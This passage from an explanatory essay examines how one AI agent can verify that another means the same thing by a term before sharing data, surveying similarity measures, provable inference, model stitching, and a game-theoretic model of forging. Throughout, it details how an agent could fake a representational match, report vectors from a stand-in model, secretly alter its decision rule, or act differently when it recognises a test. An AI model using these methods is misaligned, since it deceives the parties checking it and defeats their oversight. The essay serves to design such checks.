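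The birds and bicycles cluster around the points (1, 8) and (8, 1), and the dogs and aeroplanes around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The two centres are 9.9 apart in both cases, but the angle between them is 76 degrees for birds and bicycles and zero for dogs and aeroplanes. Both systems therefore separate birds from bicycles, but only the distance-based system separates dogs from aeroplanes. Dujmović and colleagues found that the two systems' similarity tables correlated highly for the birds and bicycles and weakly for the dogs and aeroplanes.

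A small example shows how this happens. Birds are at (1, 8) and (2, 8), bicycles at (8, 1) and (8, 2), dogs at (1, 2) and (2, 1), and aeroplanes at (6, 10) and (10, 6). Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

| Pair | Straight-line distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two birds, or two bicycles | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| A bird and a bicycle | 8.5 to 9.9 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
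| Two dogs | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| Two aeroplanes | 5.7 | 0.12 |
| A dog and an aeroplane | 9.4 to 9.8 | 0.00 to 0.16 |

The two kinds of distance correlate at 0.99 over the birds and bicycles, but at −0.52 over the dogs and aeroplanes. Dujmović and colleagues call the false resemblance a mimic effect, and its dependence on the sample a modulation effect. If A were the distance-based system and B the angle-based one, it would help B fake agreement to be tested on the birds and bicycles.

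The researchers produced the mimic effect on purpose in their experiments with planted cues. They measured the distances between ten image categories in a normally trained network, then searched for ten pixel positions with a similar pattern of distances. They tried random arrangements, kept those whose distances had a correlation above 0.70 with the network's, and adjusted them until the correlation exceeded 0.90. They then gave each training image one pixel whose position revealed its category.

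On test images with the pixel, a network trained this way had about as high an RSA score with the normal network as two normal networks had with each other. The match was poor without this cue, as in the comparison with the monkey brain, so a developer who knew about such a cue could propose items that carry it.

That search required access to the other network's geometry, but another experiment didn't need it. The researchers placed the pixels by hand, using only the hierarchy of the categories. For example, they put pixels for animate things close together, and did the same with pixels for faces. The resulting networks matched recordings from the human visual cortex about as well as a network trained on natural images, while networks trained with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse. A forger might therefore need only common knowledge about which things belong together.

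Averaging over categories doesn't explain these results. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* reports that in image-by-image comparisons with the monkey brain, networks with favourable cues scored even higher than normally trained ones.

Dujmović and colleagues say their results don't establish whether such cues explain the similarities other researchers have reported. A follow-up paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that these cues probably exist in the image sets researchers use. Both papers recommend experiments that manipulate the items. The earlier paper also suggests "controversial" items, for which rival models make different predictions.

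A could apply this advice by testing cases that the possible meanings of "share" would classify differently, such as free copies, paid access and temporary loans. A would have to think of the rival meanings in advance, and still couldn't learn B's rule from the vectors for these cases. But B would find it harder to pass by relying on a convenient sample.

### Layers, training runs and reference items

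A deep network produces a set of vectors at every layer, and B could try every set and report the one that scores best. Early layers are a good place to look. Klabunde and colleagues describe research finding that the simple features in early layers can't clearly distinguish between inputs, so the similarity table mostly reflects how alike the inputs are. Two quite different models can then look similar because they received the same inputs. Short lists inflate uncorrected CKA, and in another experiment in the survey they also tended to raise the similarity between two image networks on a different measure.

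B's developer may also have several versions of the same network to choose from. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that versions that do the same job equally well can have different geometries. In the paper's simplest example, four units with preferred directions 90 degrees apart encode a direction on a circle. If all four preferred directions are rotated by the same angle φ, a linear readout can recover the input perfectly whatever φ is.

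If the inputs are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the dot product of the units' responses to neighbouring inputs is sin φ cos φ, which varies between 0 and 0.5, while for opposite inputs it is always 0. A checker who used only two opposite inputs would therefore see the same similarity table for every φ. With all four inputs, the linear CKA between the versions with φ = 0 and φ = 45 degrees is only 0.82, even though both encode the direction perfectly.

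The researchers then trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten character. CKA between two networks fell sharply as the difference between their offsets grew, with a correlation of −0.91. A network's offset had no clear relation to how well it reconstructed the images.

This is the converse of the mimic effect, and it mainly causes false alarms between honest agents. But a developer with many equally good training runs could report the one that fits A best. In some experiments the table also kept changing during further training, so the developer could choose among snapshots of a single run. It is unknown how much this would help B in a large language model. In the simple model, the variation shrinks from 0.5 with four units to about 0.025 with sixteen, though training sometimes makes many units behave like four.

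Reference items matter because they determine the rotation. Suppose A and B align their spaces using only "store" and "delete", which lie in opposite directions on one axis. A map that leaves everything in place fits them perfectly, and so does one that flips the plane over that axis. The first map puts B's "share" at (0, 1), and the second puts it at (0, −1). Describing each term by its cosines with the reference items doesn't distinguish these positions, since both have a cosine of 0 with "store" and "delete".

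In a 300-dimensional embedding, fifty reference items span at most 50 dimensions, so fitting a map to them doesn't determine how to rotate the rest. If only a fifth of the squared length of each agent's vector for "share" lies within that span, and the agents agree on that part, the cosine between the two vectors can be anywhere from −0.6 to 1, depending on the rotation. Whoever fits the map can choose the rotation that makes the agents appear to agree most. A should therefore fit the map itself, using reference items it has chosen to cover the directions around "share".

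### A model that never acts

B can avoid all these complications by taking its vectors from another model, such as a public embedding model, an older version of B or a copy of A's own model, while a separate model makes every decision. B's developer has to pay to run a second model, but B keeps all its abilities and the developer doesn't have to compromise between a good match and the policy they want.

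B can also use a stand-in to answer sentences it didn't anticipate. When A sends a new sentence, B passes it to the stand-in and returns the stand-in's genuine vector. Testing with random items, several layers and several similarity measures won't expose the stand-in, because it is a complete model with a consistent geometry.

A could try to check whether the reported vectors predict what B does. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) suggests that this test can easily identify the wrong model. The study used each of twenty vision models to simulate judgements about sets of three images, then adjusted every model's vectors with a linear map to predict those judgements as well as possible. Even with millions of judgements, the model that had produced them was the best predictor less than 80 percent of the time.

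That is far better than the 5 percent expected from guessing, but A would still be wrong in more than one case in five. A can make the test stricter by not refitting the vectors, although an honest agent's readout may also weight some directions more than others. The study concerned general judgements of similarity, so a test aimed at the disputed term might do better. To rule out a stand-in entirely, A would need something like a cryptographic proof that the model that produced the vectors is the one that acts.

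### Evidence that fits every model

No one seems to have studied an agent that picks favourable items for a structural check. The nearest adversarial research concerns disputes over stolen models. A developer who suspects theft has to convince a judge that another company's model derives from the developer's own. Many methods use test inputs to which the original model gives unusual answers. If the suspect model gives the same answers, the judge infers that it is a copy.

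*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a dishonest accuser can make an unrelated model appear to match its own. The accuser makes small changes to images until its own model and several others it has trained separately misclassify them. Such errors often carry over to models the accuser has never seen. The accuser can therefore register the images before the suspect model exists, so requiring evidence to carry an earlier timestamp gives no protection.

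The table shows results for one well-known method, tested on suspect models whose design and training data differed from the accuser's. The middle threshold is the average match rate of independent models and real copies. The strict threshold is the lowest match rate among the real copies.

| Unrelated suspect model | Match with the accuser's answers | Middle threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
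| Classifier for CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| Classifier for ten ImageNet categories | 72.6% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Amazon's commercial face-analysis service | 68.4% | 42.4% | 59.0% |

Liu and colleagues tested six methods against these three models. All 18 false claims passed the middle threshold, and 15 passed the strict one. Preparing the images took 9 to 19 minutes, not counting training the extra models. The accuser's model could also be fairly poor. On CIFAR-10, where the suspect model had 86.3 percent accuracy, an accuser's model with 75 percent was enough to pass the middle threshold for every method.

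Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, used a trick closer to what B needs. Some ownership tests compare two models' outputs in general rather than looking for shared mistakes. Against these tests, the attacker alters the inputs to make them unusually easy, so that all competent models classify them correctly and with high confidence. The outputs then look alike whether or not one model is a copy of the other.

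The attack cut the average distance between unrelated models, as measured by a method called ModelDiff, from 0.131 to 0.093 on pictures of dogs. Real copies averaged 0.108, so the unrelated models looked closer than the copies did. Under another method, Zest, the attack cut the distance from 0.177 to 0.114, but the unrelated models still looked farther apart than real copies, which averaged 0.095.

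These studies compared outputs, and their attackers could alter images pixel by pixel, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often B would pass a structural check. But B could do something similar without altering any inputs, by proposing terms that every competent model places in much the same way, such as numbers, colours and days of the week.

Shao and colleagues defend against false claims by fixing a target in advance. They choose a signature, a list of entries that are each 1 or −1, and alter the test inputs until the protected model's outputs match it. The suspect model's outputs must then match the same signature, rather than just resemble the protected model's on inputs the accuser chose. Easy inputs no longer help the accuser, because universal agreement doesn't produce a particular signature. If an unrelated model had an independent 50% chance of matching each of 32 entries,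 it would match them all about once in four billion tries. In the tests, the defence stopped every false claim, recognised every real copy and raised no false alarms on unrelated models.

A can't use this method unchanged, because a signature identifies one model and its copies, while A wants to accept any separately built agent that means the same thing by "share". But A can fix the items, layer, reference items and threshold before B reports anything, which would stop B from trying many comparisons and submitting the best one.

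Fixing the test items in advance isn't enough if B proposed them. Liu and colleagues' accuser also committed to its evidence early. They suggest that the judge either generate the test inputs or try the accuser's inputs on independent models. If those models match too, the evidence is worthless. A could run the same comparison on a few models known to use "share" differently. If those models pass, the list of items can't detect the difference A cares about. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser could learn to get around the judge's models through repeated claims, so A should also limit how often B may try.

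### Reading silence as bad news

B's choice of items is also a disclosure problem, in which one party decides which facts to show another. Nair, Ghalme and colleagues (2022) study a version of it in *Strategic Representation*, where a system describes an item to a user by showing some of its features. The system can leave features out but can't invent any. The user first commits to a decision rule, and the system then chooses which features to show, always trying to get the user to say yes. The user therefore says yes to an item if the rule accepts at least one permitted selection of its features.

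Suppose A and B have 1,000 terms in common, and A requires B to report 50 of them, with at least 45 matching. If B picks the terms, it passes as long as 45 of the 1,000 match, or 4.5 percent. If A draws the 50 terms at random, even an agent that agrees on 700 of the 1,000 has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing.

Nair and colleagues provide an algorithm that learns a rule to minimise the user's errors despite such selection. They find a trade-off between the effort of learning and the user's exposure to manipulation. The algorithm learns from past items whose true value the user knows. A would need a record of earlier agents and how each actually used its terms, which few checkers are likely to have.

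When B may show only 50 terms out of 1,000, A can't conclude much from any one omission. If B could have reported every term, A should arguably treat silence about a term as bad news. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, both made this argument about sellers in 1981.

Suppose agents' real agreement with A about "free copy" is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each agent can prove its figure or say nothing. If A credits silent agents with the average, 0.5, every agent above 0.5 does better by disclosing. The remaining silent agents average 0.25, so those above 0.25 disclose too. This continues until only the agents with the lowest agreement have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling. Several of its assumptions fail for embeddings, so B may still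 gain by leaving terms out.

The most serious failure is that A can't verify the vectors. The sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models can withhold the truth but can't lie successfully. But an agent whose real agreement is 0.1 doesn't need to stay silent if it can report a vector that scores 0.9, either invented or taken from a stand-in.

A may also not know whether B has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye analysed this uncertainty in a 1985 study of why companies withhold information. Suppose a quarter of agents have no vector for "free copy", and their agreement with A would average 0.5. In equilibrium, agents that do have a vector stay silent if their agreement is below 1/3. Half of the silent agents then have no vector and average 0.5, while the other half are hiding one and average 1/6. The average across both groups is 1/3, so an agent just below that level gains nothing by disclosing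 its vector. The bottom third of agents with a vector can therefore hide among those with an innocent reason for silence, and private vocabularies make such reasons common.

Honest agents may have other reasons to withhold vectors, such as protecting a trade secret or their users' data. The more of them that do so, the less A can infer from missing vectors.

The argument also requires both sides to agree on which reports are favourable. In Milgrom's analysis, good news is a report that makes it more likely that the product is good, and a high similarity score doesn't always qualify. The unrelated language models that Tang and colleagues compared all scored well below 1, while a rotated copy of A's vectors would score exactly 1. A nearly perfect score from a supposedly independent agent could therefore be bad news, and A might sensibly set an upper limit as well as a lower one. A stand-in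 from a public model would probably still score below the upper limit.

Even if B truthfully disclosed all its vectors, A wouldn't learn B's rule. Unravelling is more useful when A asks B how it would judge particular cases instead of asking for vectors. B can hardly claim not to know whether a free copy counts as sharing, so if it refuses to say, A has good reason not to hand over the data.

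## Tying reported vectors to what the agent does

A learns something from B's answer to a question about free copies, or from B's vectors, only if they come from the model that later handles the data. In the basic case nothing ensures this, so B's developer could produce the vectors, the answers and the later conduct each with a different model. Cryptography can tie all three to the same model, but to learn which rule B follows, A also has to test B's readout or see B's verdicts.

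### Fixing the model before the test

A commitment is a short string that a developer publishes to fix a model in advance, usually without revealing it. A common way to make one is to build a Merkle tree. The developer cuts the weights into blocks and computes a hash of each, a short number that changes unpredictably if any part of the block changes. They then hash the hashes in pairs and repeat until one is left, called the root. Nobody knows a practical way to find different weights with the same root. With a million blocks, the developer can later show that a given block belongs to the committed model by revealing the block and 20 hashes.

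B's developer should publish the root before A draws its probe inputs, so that the developer can't retrain B to suit those inputs or search old snapshots for the one that fits best. A should also accept only one root. If the developer could register 100 versions, each with an independent 1 percent chance of passing, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one passed.

Even with the weights fixed, B's developer could add a hidden instruction that free copies don't count as sharing. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) therefore commits to the hidden prompts, number formats and sampling rule as well as the weights.

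A commitment stops B from adapting to the test, but B in the five-word example doesn't need to adapt. Its developer can commit to the model that measures everything against "sell", report that model's vectors and pass. The developer could also commit to one model and report vectors from another, because a root alone doesn't show which model produced the vectors.

### Proving where the vectors came from

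A proof of inference is a file showing that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. The checker doesn't have to rerun the model, and in some systems never sees the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. Such proofs would expose the substitution.

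Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying and adding, and a technique called sumcheck lets a checker test a long sum at a random point. A single dot product is enough to show the idea. Under B's rule, "free copy" scores 0.28, which is the dot product of (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying both vectors by ten gives the whole numbers (−6, 8) and (6, 8), whose dot product is 28. For each vector, draw the straight line that has the first entry at x = 0 and the second at x = 1:

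v(x) = −6 + 14x and w(x) = 6 + 2x.

The product of v(x) and w(x) is g(x) = −36 + 72x + 28x². B sends g to the checker, who confirms that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed 28 and then picks a random number, say 5. The checker finds that g(5) = 1,024 and that v(5) × w(5) = 64 × 16 = 1,024, so the claim holds. The checker can use the commitment to confirm v(5) and w(5) without seeing the vectors. Each doubling of the sum's length adds one round.

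Suppose B claims 80, the score that "free copy" would get under A's rule. B then has to send a different quadratic, one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 80. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws the random number from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so B would almost certainly fail the check.

This only works if the arithmetic is exact. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, whose sums can change with the order of addition. Solberg uses an integer version of the model and calculates modulo a prime of about 2³¹. But numbers that differ by a multiple of the prime then look the same. For instance, 28 and 80 are equal modulo 13, so B's false claim would pass. Sable prevents this by keeping both sides of every equation too small to wrap around.

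Not long ago, such proofs were too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cited a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Sable takes about 0.02 seconds per token for a model with 32 billion, though it proves thousands of tokens together. The largest model in the table is the one Anthropic and its partners used to test their system, FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports most of its figures.

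| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters each | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any token |
| Proving speed on one GPU | 44 tokens per second (Qwen2.5-32B) | 110 tokens per second |
| Cost relative to ordinary inference | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Size of a proof | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens |
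| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

The two cost ratios use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is cheaper. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Fifty terms, each in a sentence or two totaling 80 tokens, come to about the same length, so the price gives B no reason to refuse. B might still refuse in order to keep its weights secret, since Solberg warns that repeated proofs would leak closed weights after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve avoids this with a hiding commitment, which takes 39 minutes to prepare and then covers roughly 16 million requests.

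These systems prove a model's text output, whereas A wants proof of the model's internal vectors. Extending them to cover vectors is probably a small change, since Sable already commits to the intermediate values of the computation. B could then no longer report invented vectors or a rotated copy of A's. B also couldn't report vectors from a stand-in model, provided that its later responses come with proofs under the same root.

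Even with a proof that its reported vectors come from the committed model, B could report units that reproduce A's geometry but that nothing else in the model uses. Vectors that the developer shaped by retraining or poisoning would also pass, because they too come from the committed model. A proof that ends at the reported vectors also doesn't cover the dot product that gave "free copy" a score of 0.28, and it leaves B's readout as private as before.

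A proof that continues to the output shows what the readout did with one input, but B could still run the model repeatedly and submit the convenient answer. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that calls free copying "sharing" only 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten tries. Solberg prevents B from choosing among answers this way by deriving the random seed from a number the client supplies. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and by default each of its proofs covers only the single most likely next token.

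The integer model also doesn't exactly match the original. On one set of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the ordinary model at 86.3 percent of positions. If B proves its answers with the integer version but works with the ordinary one, the two could well give different verdicts on borderline cases.

Finally, a proof of inference covers only the model. If B's operator has another program send free copies to a partner, every proof is still valid. The proof also doesn't constrain what the committed model is inclined to do. Song explicitly excludes cases where a model strategically shortens its own reasoning.

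### Spot checks and fingerprints

Other methods need less computation, though most are meant to catch providers who cut costs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value of a run, then reveals only the values along one path through the network and the weights involved. The paper reports that committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a full run of Llama-2-7B.

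Song also checks randomly chosen parts of the computation. At the default settings, a provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. That may be tolerable when the worry is that the provider is secretly using a cheaper model, which would change nearly everything. These checks are little help to A, who is worried about one term and should ask for a full proof of the vectors around it.

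Another option is to store a compact fingerprint of the activations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses a model's internal activations into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Storing the full vectors would take about a thousand times more space for a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors at two bytes per number. The checker runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The tests covered models with up to 70 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues instead compare the generated tokens with the predictions of a trusted copy.

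Both methods require the checker to have the model. If A had B's weights, it could run B privately on as many cases as it liked, and would need the fingerprint only to confirm that the model it had examined was the one in use. But Ong and colleagues found slight fine-tuning hard to detect, and slight fine-tuning may be enough to change a policy on free copies. A full cryptographic proof doesn't have this weakness, because changing even one weight changes the root.

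### Running one agent's vectors through the other's layers

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's vectors. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, cut two trained networks at the same layer and joined the front of the first to the back of the second:

F(x) = T₂(S(R₁(x))),

where R₁ is the front of the first network, T₂ is the back of the second, and S is a simple linear map between them. Both networks stay frozen, and only S can change.

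They tried this with three kinds of image network, using pairs that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained S to make the combined network imitate the second one, accuracy usually stayed close to the original. In ResNet-20, one of the three kinds, even the worst join kept 80 percent of the original accuracy. Fitting S to the vectors alone, as a structural check does, worked at many layers but ruined accuracy at several others.

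In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself. S began as the identity, so the combined network was initially the same as the original. They then trained S to lower the CKA between the vectors on either side of the join while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, successful stitches between separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92. Conversely, rotating a network's vectors leaves CKA at 1 but usually makes them useless to the layers that follow.

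Csiszárik and colleagues acknowledge that such work could help someone evade detection based on representational similarity. Their experiment is closer to the case of a model thief, who wants a low similarity score, than to B's. It also shows that a stitching test can give A evidence that CKA doesn't.

The strength of the evidence from stitching depends on whose encoder is connected to whose readout. Suppose A connects B's encoder to A's readout, using the quarter turn from the Procrustes alignment. B's vector for "free copy" is mapped to (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0.8 and is forbidden. The combined system agrees with A on all five terms, but only because A's rule determines every decision.

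Stitching A's encoder to B's readout does test B's rule. "Free copy" now scores 0.28, so the combined system allows it and A can see the difference. To run this test, A needs B's later layers or a way to send vectors into them, which it might have if the two agents already communicate in vectors.

A must also avoid training the map S to make the stitch succeed, because S could then hide the disagreement. If S turns A's vectors a further 37 degrees clockwise, A's "share" lands on the direction that B's rule uses, and B's rule gives every term the same score as A's rule does, including 0.8 for "free copy". A should fit S to the vectors alone, freeze it, and then compare the verdicts. This causes more false alarms, because that kind of fit often failed between honest networks.

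### When two models use different cues

Stitching can also succeed between networks that rely on different features. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained one network on small photographs with an added pixel whose colour indicated the category. The network did only slightly better than chance on photographs without the pixel. Yet when they joined its front to the back of a normal network and tested the result on images with the pixel, the two networks scored as highly similar under ordinary stitching at the deeper layers. Smith and colleagues reported the same kind of problem in 2025.

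The remedy is to look for inputs that the front network can't tell apart. For a real image x, Athanasiadis and colleagues start with random noise and adjust it until it becomes an image x′ with nearly the same vector:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖ ≤ ρ,

where f is the front network and ρ is a small tolerance. They train the map S on these synthetic images, with the second network's own response to each as the target, and then test the stitched network on real images. If both networks ignore the same details, the second responds to x′ much as it would to x, and the map carries over. But if the first network relies on the pixel, x′ may be little more than noise with the right pixel in it. The second network then gives a meaningless response, and the map learns nothing useful.

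With this change, the measured similarity between the pixel-reading network and the normal one quickly fell to chance. Networks trained on ordinary photographs from different starting weights lost much less similarity. The researchers found similar patterns in several architectures, including transformers, but only for image classification. Applying the method to language would be harder because words, unlike pixels, cannot be adjusted in tiny steps.

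A could use such a test against an agent whose geometry matches only through a planted cue, like the pixel-trained networks of Dujmović and colleagues. The test wouldn't expose B's altered rule, because it scores the stitched network against the second network's own predictions. With B's readout at the back, B would score perfectly, as it would with the adapters of Almudévar and Ortega. To detect the altered rule, A has to compare the stitched network's output with A's own verdicts.

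### Changing a vector and watching what B does

A can test B's readout more directly by changing the vector for a term while B is running. If the two agents mean the same thing by the term, A should be able to predict how B's behavior changes.

In the five-word example, A could turn B's vector for "store" step by step through "sell", "share" and "free copy" towards "delete", checking at each step whether B would carry out the action. A's own rule forbids everything between 44 and 136 degrees from "store", but A would find that B refuses between 8 and 99 degrees. A would then have worked out B's rule, a range centred on "sell" at 53 degrees, without seeing the weights of B's readout.

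In 300 dimensions, A would need about 300 well-spread switching points to determine a rule of this simple form, and real readouts have many layers and far more complicated boundaries. But A could still follow the line from "share" to "free copy", where it most needs to know the answer.

This test also catches decoys. B's conduct doesn't change when A alters units that feed into nothing, or when A alters a vector in a stand-in model while another model makes the decisions.

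If B's behaviour doesn't change, B may still be honest. A language model stores information about a word in several layers and in the vectors of neighbouring words, so B might recover the original meaning from the rest of the sentence. Large changes to a vector can also push a model into states it never normally reaches. A should therefore keep the changes small and compare their effects with those of random changes of the same size.

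The main obstacle is that A needs write access to B's network, not just read access. B's developer could make the changes on A's behalf, but A would then need proof that the developer made them and that the committed model computed everything afterwards.

### Putting free copies to the test

A can get much of the same information without B's weights or vectors by asking B to decide a case on which the possible rules give different verdicts. In the plane of the five words, A's and B's rules differ over about 74 of the 360 degrees, so a randomly chosen direction would expose the difference only about one time in five, while "free copy" exposes it immediately.

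If A doesn't know what other rule B might follow, A can sensibly start with cases near the edge of its own rule, because a slightly shifted rule would give different answers there first. A might ask about a temporary loan, a summary of the data, or access for a subsidiary. This strategy can miss an isolated exception, such as permission to give free copies to one partner.

A should test how B acts as well as how it defines its terms. A language model can explain that giving away a free copy is a form of sharing and then send the file when a partner asks for it. The two responses come from different contexts and needn't follow the same rule. A could give B some harmless data under the same promise, have someone request a free copy, and see whether B hands it over.

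Commitment and proof make such a test more valuable because they prevent B from using one model for the test and another for the work. At Solberg's price, proving a hundred test requests of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $6.40. Proving all of B's later work would multiply its computing bill more than fortyfold, but proving a random 2 percent would about double it. B would have to commit to each response before A chose which ones to check. Even with valid proofs, behavioural tests cover only the cases A tries, and an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test.

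## When faking a match would pay

Even if B can forge a match, it may have no reason to. An agent is strategic here if it chooses its report by comparing how the checker would respond to the alternatives. Such an agent isn't necessarily dishonest, because this comparison leads it to report truthfully when the risk of discovery is high enough. An agent that misleads A by accident isn't strategic, and the threat of a penalty won't change its report because it doesn't know the report is misleading.

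*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes Ward and colleagues' test for intent, which makes no assumptions about an agent's inner life. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose its policy. The outcome counts as the reason if another policy would suit the agent just as well were the outcome guaranteed to happen anyway. Suppose B's developer pays to reshape B's vectors so that A will believe the two agents agree. If A were certain to believe this anyway, the developer would save the money, so the developer intended the false belief.

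An altered readout is a less clear case, because B's developer would want B to allow free copies whatever A believed. The developer intends to mislead A by keeping quiet about the rule, and would have no reason to keep quiet if A were certain to hold the false belief anyway.

### A game with four numbers

Let G be what B gains by acting on its private meaning undetected, L what it loses if A catches it, p the probability that A does, and c the cost of forging. Honest dealing counts as zero. If A catches B before B benefits, forging pays when

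(1 − p)G − pL > c, or equivalently p < (G − c)/(G + L).

With G = 10, L = 40 and c = 1, forging pays only if p is below 9/50, or 0.18.

Suppose the two meanings lead to different actions in 1 percent of situations, A tests B on situations drawn at random, and B can't tell tests from real cases. The probability that all n tests miss the difference is then 0.99ⁿ. Nineteen tests catch B with probability 0.174 and twenty with probability 0.182, so on average B gains 0.3 by faking a match against nineteen tests and loses 0.1 against twenty. Twenty tests are therefore enough to deter B, even though they would miss the difference about 82 percent of the time.

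Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive a condition of the same form for loan applicants who can either qualify honestly or fake what they tell the lender. In one example, qualifying honestly costs 0.6, faking a report of one's assets costs 0.2, and an applicant who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who is accepted. At a 5 percent chance of detection, faking has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40 percent, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant qualifies honestly. B also has an honest route: it can retrain its readout on A's meaning of "share". If A makes this easier, for instance by supplying labelled cases, A needs fewer tests to deter faking.

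### Rare differences and weak penalties

The table shows the smallest number of random tests that makes forging unprofitable when G = 10 and c = 1.

| Share of situations in which the meanings differ | L = 40 | L = 10 | L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 60 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 199 | 598 | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 1,985 | 5,979 | 23,025 |

These figures assume that B gains 10 however rare the difference is. If the gain shrinks in proportion to rarity, the number of tests A needs hardly changes. When forging is free and L = 40, A needs 23 tests to deter a 1 percent difference worth 10, and 25 to deter a 0.1 percent difference worth 1. The danger is a difference that is both rare and valuable, as when a single partner would pay a great deal for a copy. Random tests will seldom find it, so A needs test cases on which the rival meanings differ.

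Penalties may be impossible to enforce if B's operator has few assets, is beyond the reach of the courts or can return under another name. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cap the penalty in their model to reflect limited liability and legal limits. If B loses nothing by forging a match or by being caught, no number of random tests will deter it. A could ask for a deposit before handing over the data.

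Raising L to 90 would cut the twenty tests to ten, but only if A actually carries them out. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses what theorists call the paradox of penalties, in which a higher penalty reduces inspection rather than offending. Suppose a thorough inspection always exposes a forgery, and A loses 1 by inspecting and 20 from an undetected forgery. If neither side can commit in advance, A inspects with probability 0.18, which makes B indifferent between forging and not forging, and B forges with probability 0.05, which makes A indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. Raising L to 90 halves how often A inspects and doesn't change how often B forges. In laboratory experiments the paper cites, higher penalties did reduce inspection, though offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts. A can avoid the problem by committing to a number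 of tests before it meets B.

The assumption that B can't recognise a test is harder to defend. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is roughly the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. In each of three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear classifiers trained on the internal activations of six open-weight models also distinguished evaluation prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7.

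Suppose B recognises four tests in five and mistakes one real case in five for a test, which is roughly what a score of 0.89 allows. If B follows A's meaning whenever it suspects a test, each random test has only a 0.2 percent chance of exposing the difference, while B's gain falls from 10 to 8. A then needs 79 tests instead of 20. These figures may overstate the problem, since Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they act on that recognition. Tests that A builds from ordinary requests would probably also be harder to spot than published benchmarks.

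### What forging costs

Part of c is the effort of learning what A's geometry looks like. That effort is zero if A sends its vectors first, and very small if a public embedding model is close enough to A's. A could require both sides to commit to their vectors before either reveals them, which would stop B from copying A's vectors but not from copying a public model's.

Faking a match also requires keeping many relations consistent. Fifty terms form 1,225 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. Moving one term in the longer list changes its distances to the other 999. B could not realistically invent a plausible geometry pair by pair, but it can copy a complete one, which gets every pair right at once. Staying consistent takes substantial computation mainly when the checker keeps asking about new sentences, and even then it takes roughly as much as running a stand-in model.

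Forging can also make B worse at its work. When Davari and colleagues trained image classifiers towards chosen similarity scores, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. The loss could be larger if B moves a term that its own policy relies on. But a developer can spread the one-off costs over many checkers. If a forgery costs 1 and works on a hundred checkers, c is only 0.01 for each.

Altering the readout avoids nearly all of these difficulties. B keeps its ordinary vectors, so it doesn't have to study the geometry, keep relations consistent or risk losing other abilities. The change needn't make the network more sensitive to noise in its weights. In a language model, it might take only a few dozen training examples, as in Wallace and colleagues' mistranslation experiment.

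This has limited importance because c has a modest effect on the game. Cutting c from 1 to 0 raises the number of tests A needs from 20 to 23, and raising it to 5 lowers the number to 11. A can stop testing altogether only when c is as large as B's potential gain from forging. A will usually benefit more from better tests than from a geometry that is harder to fake.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and goals

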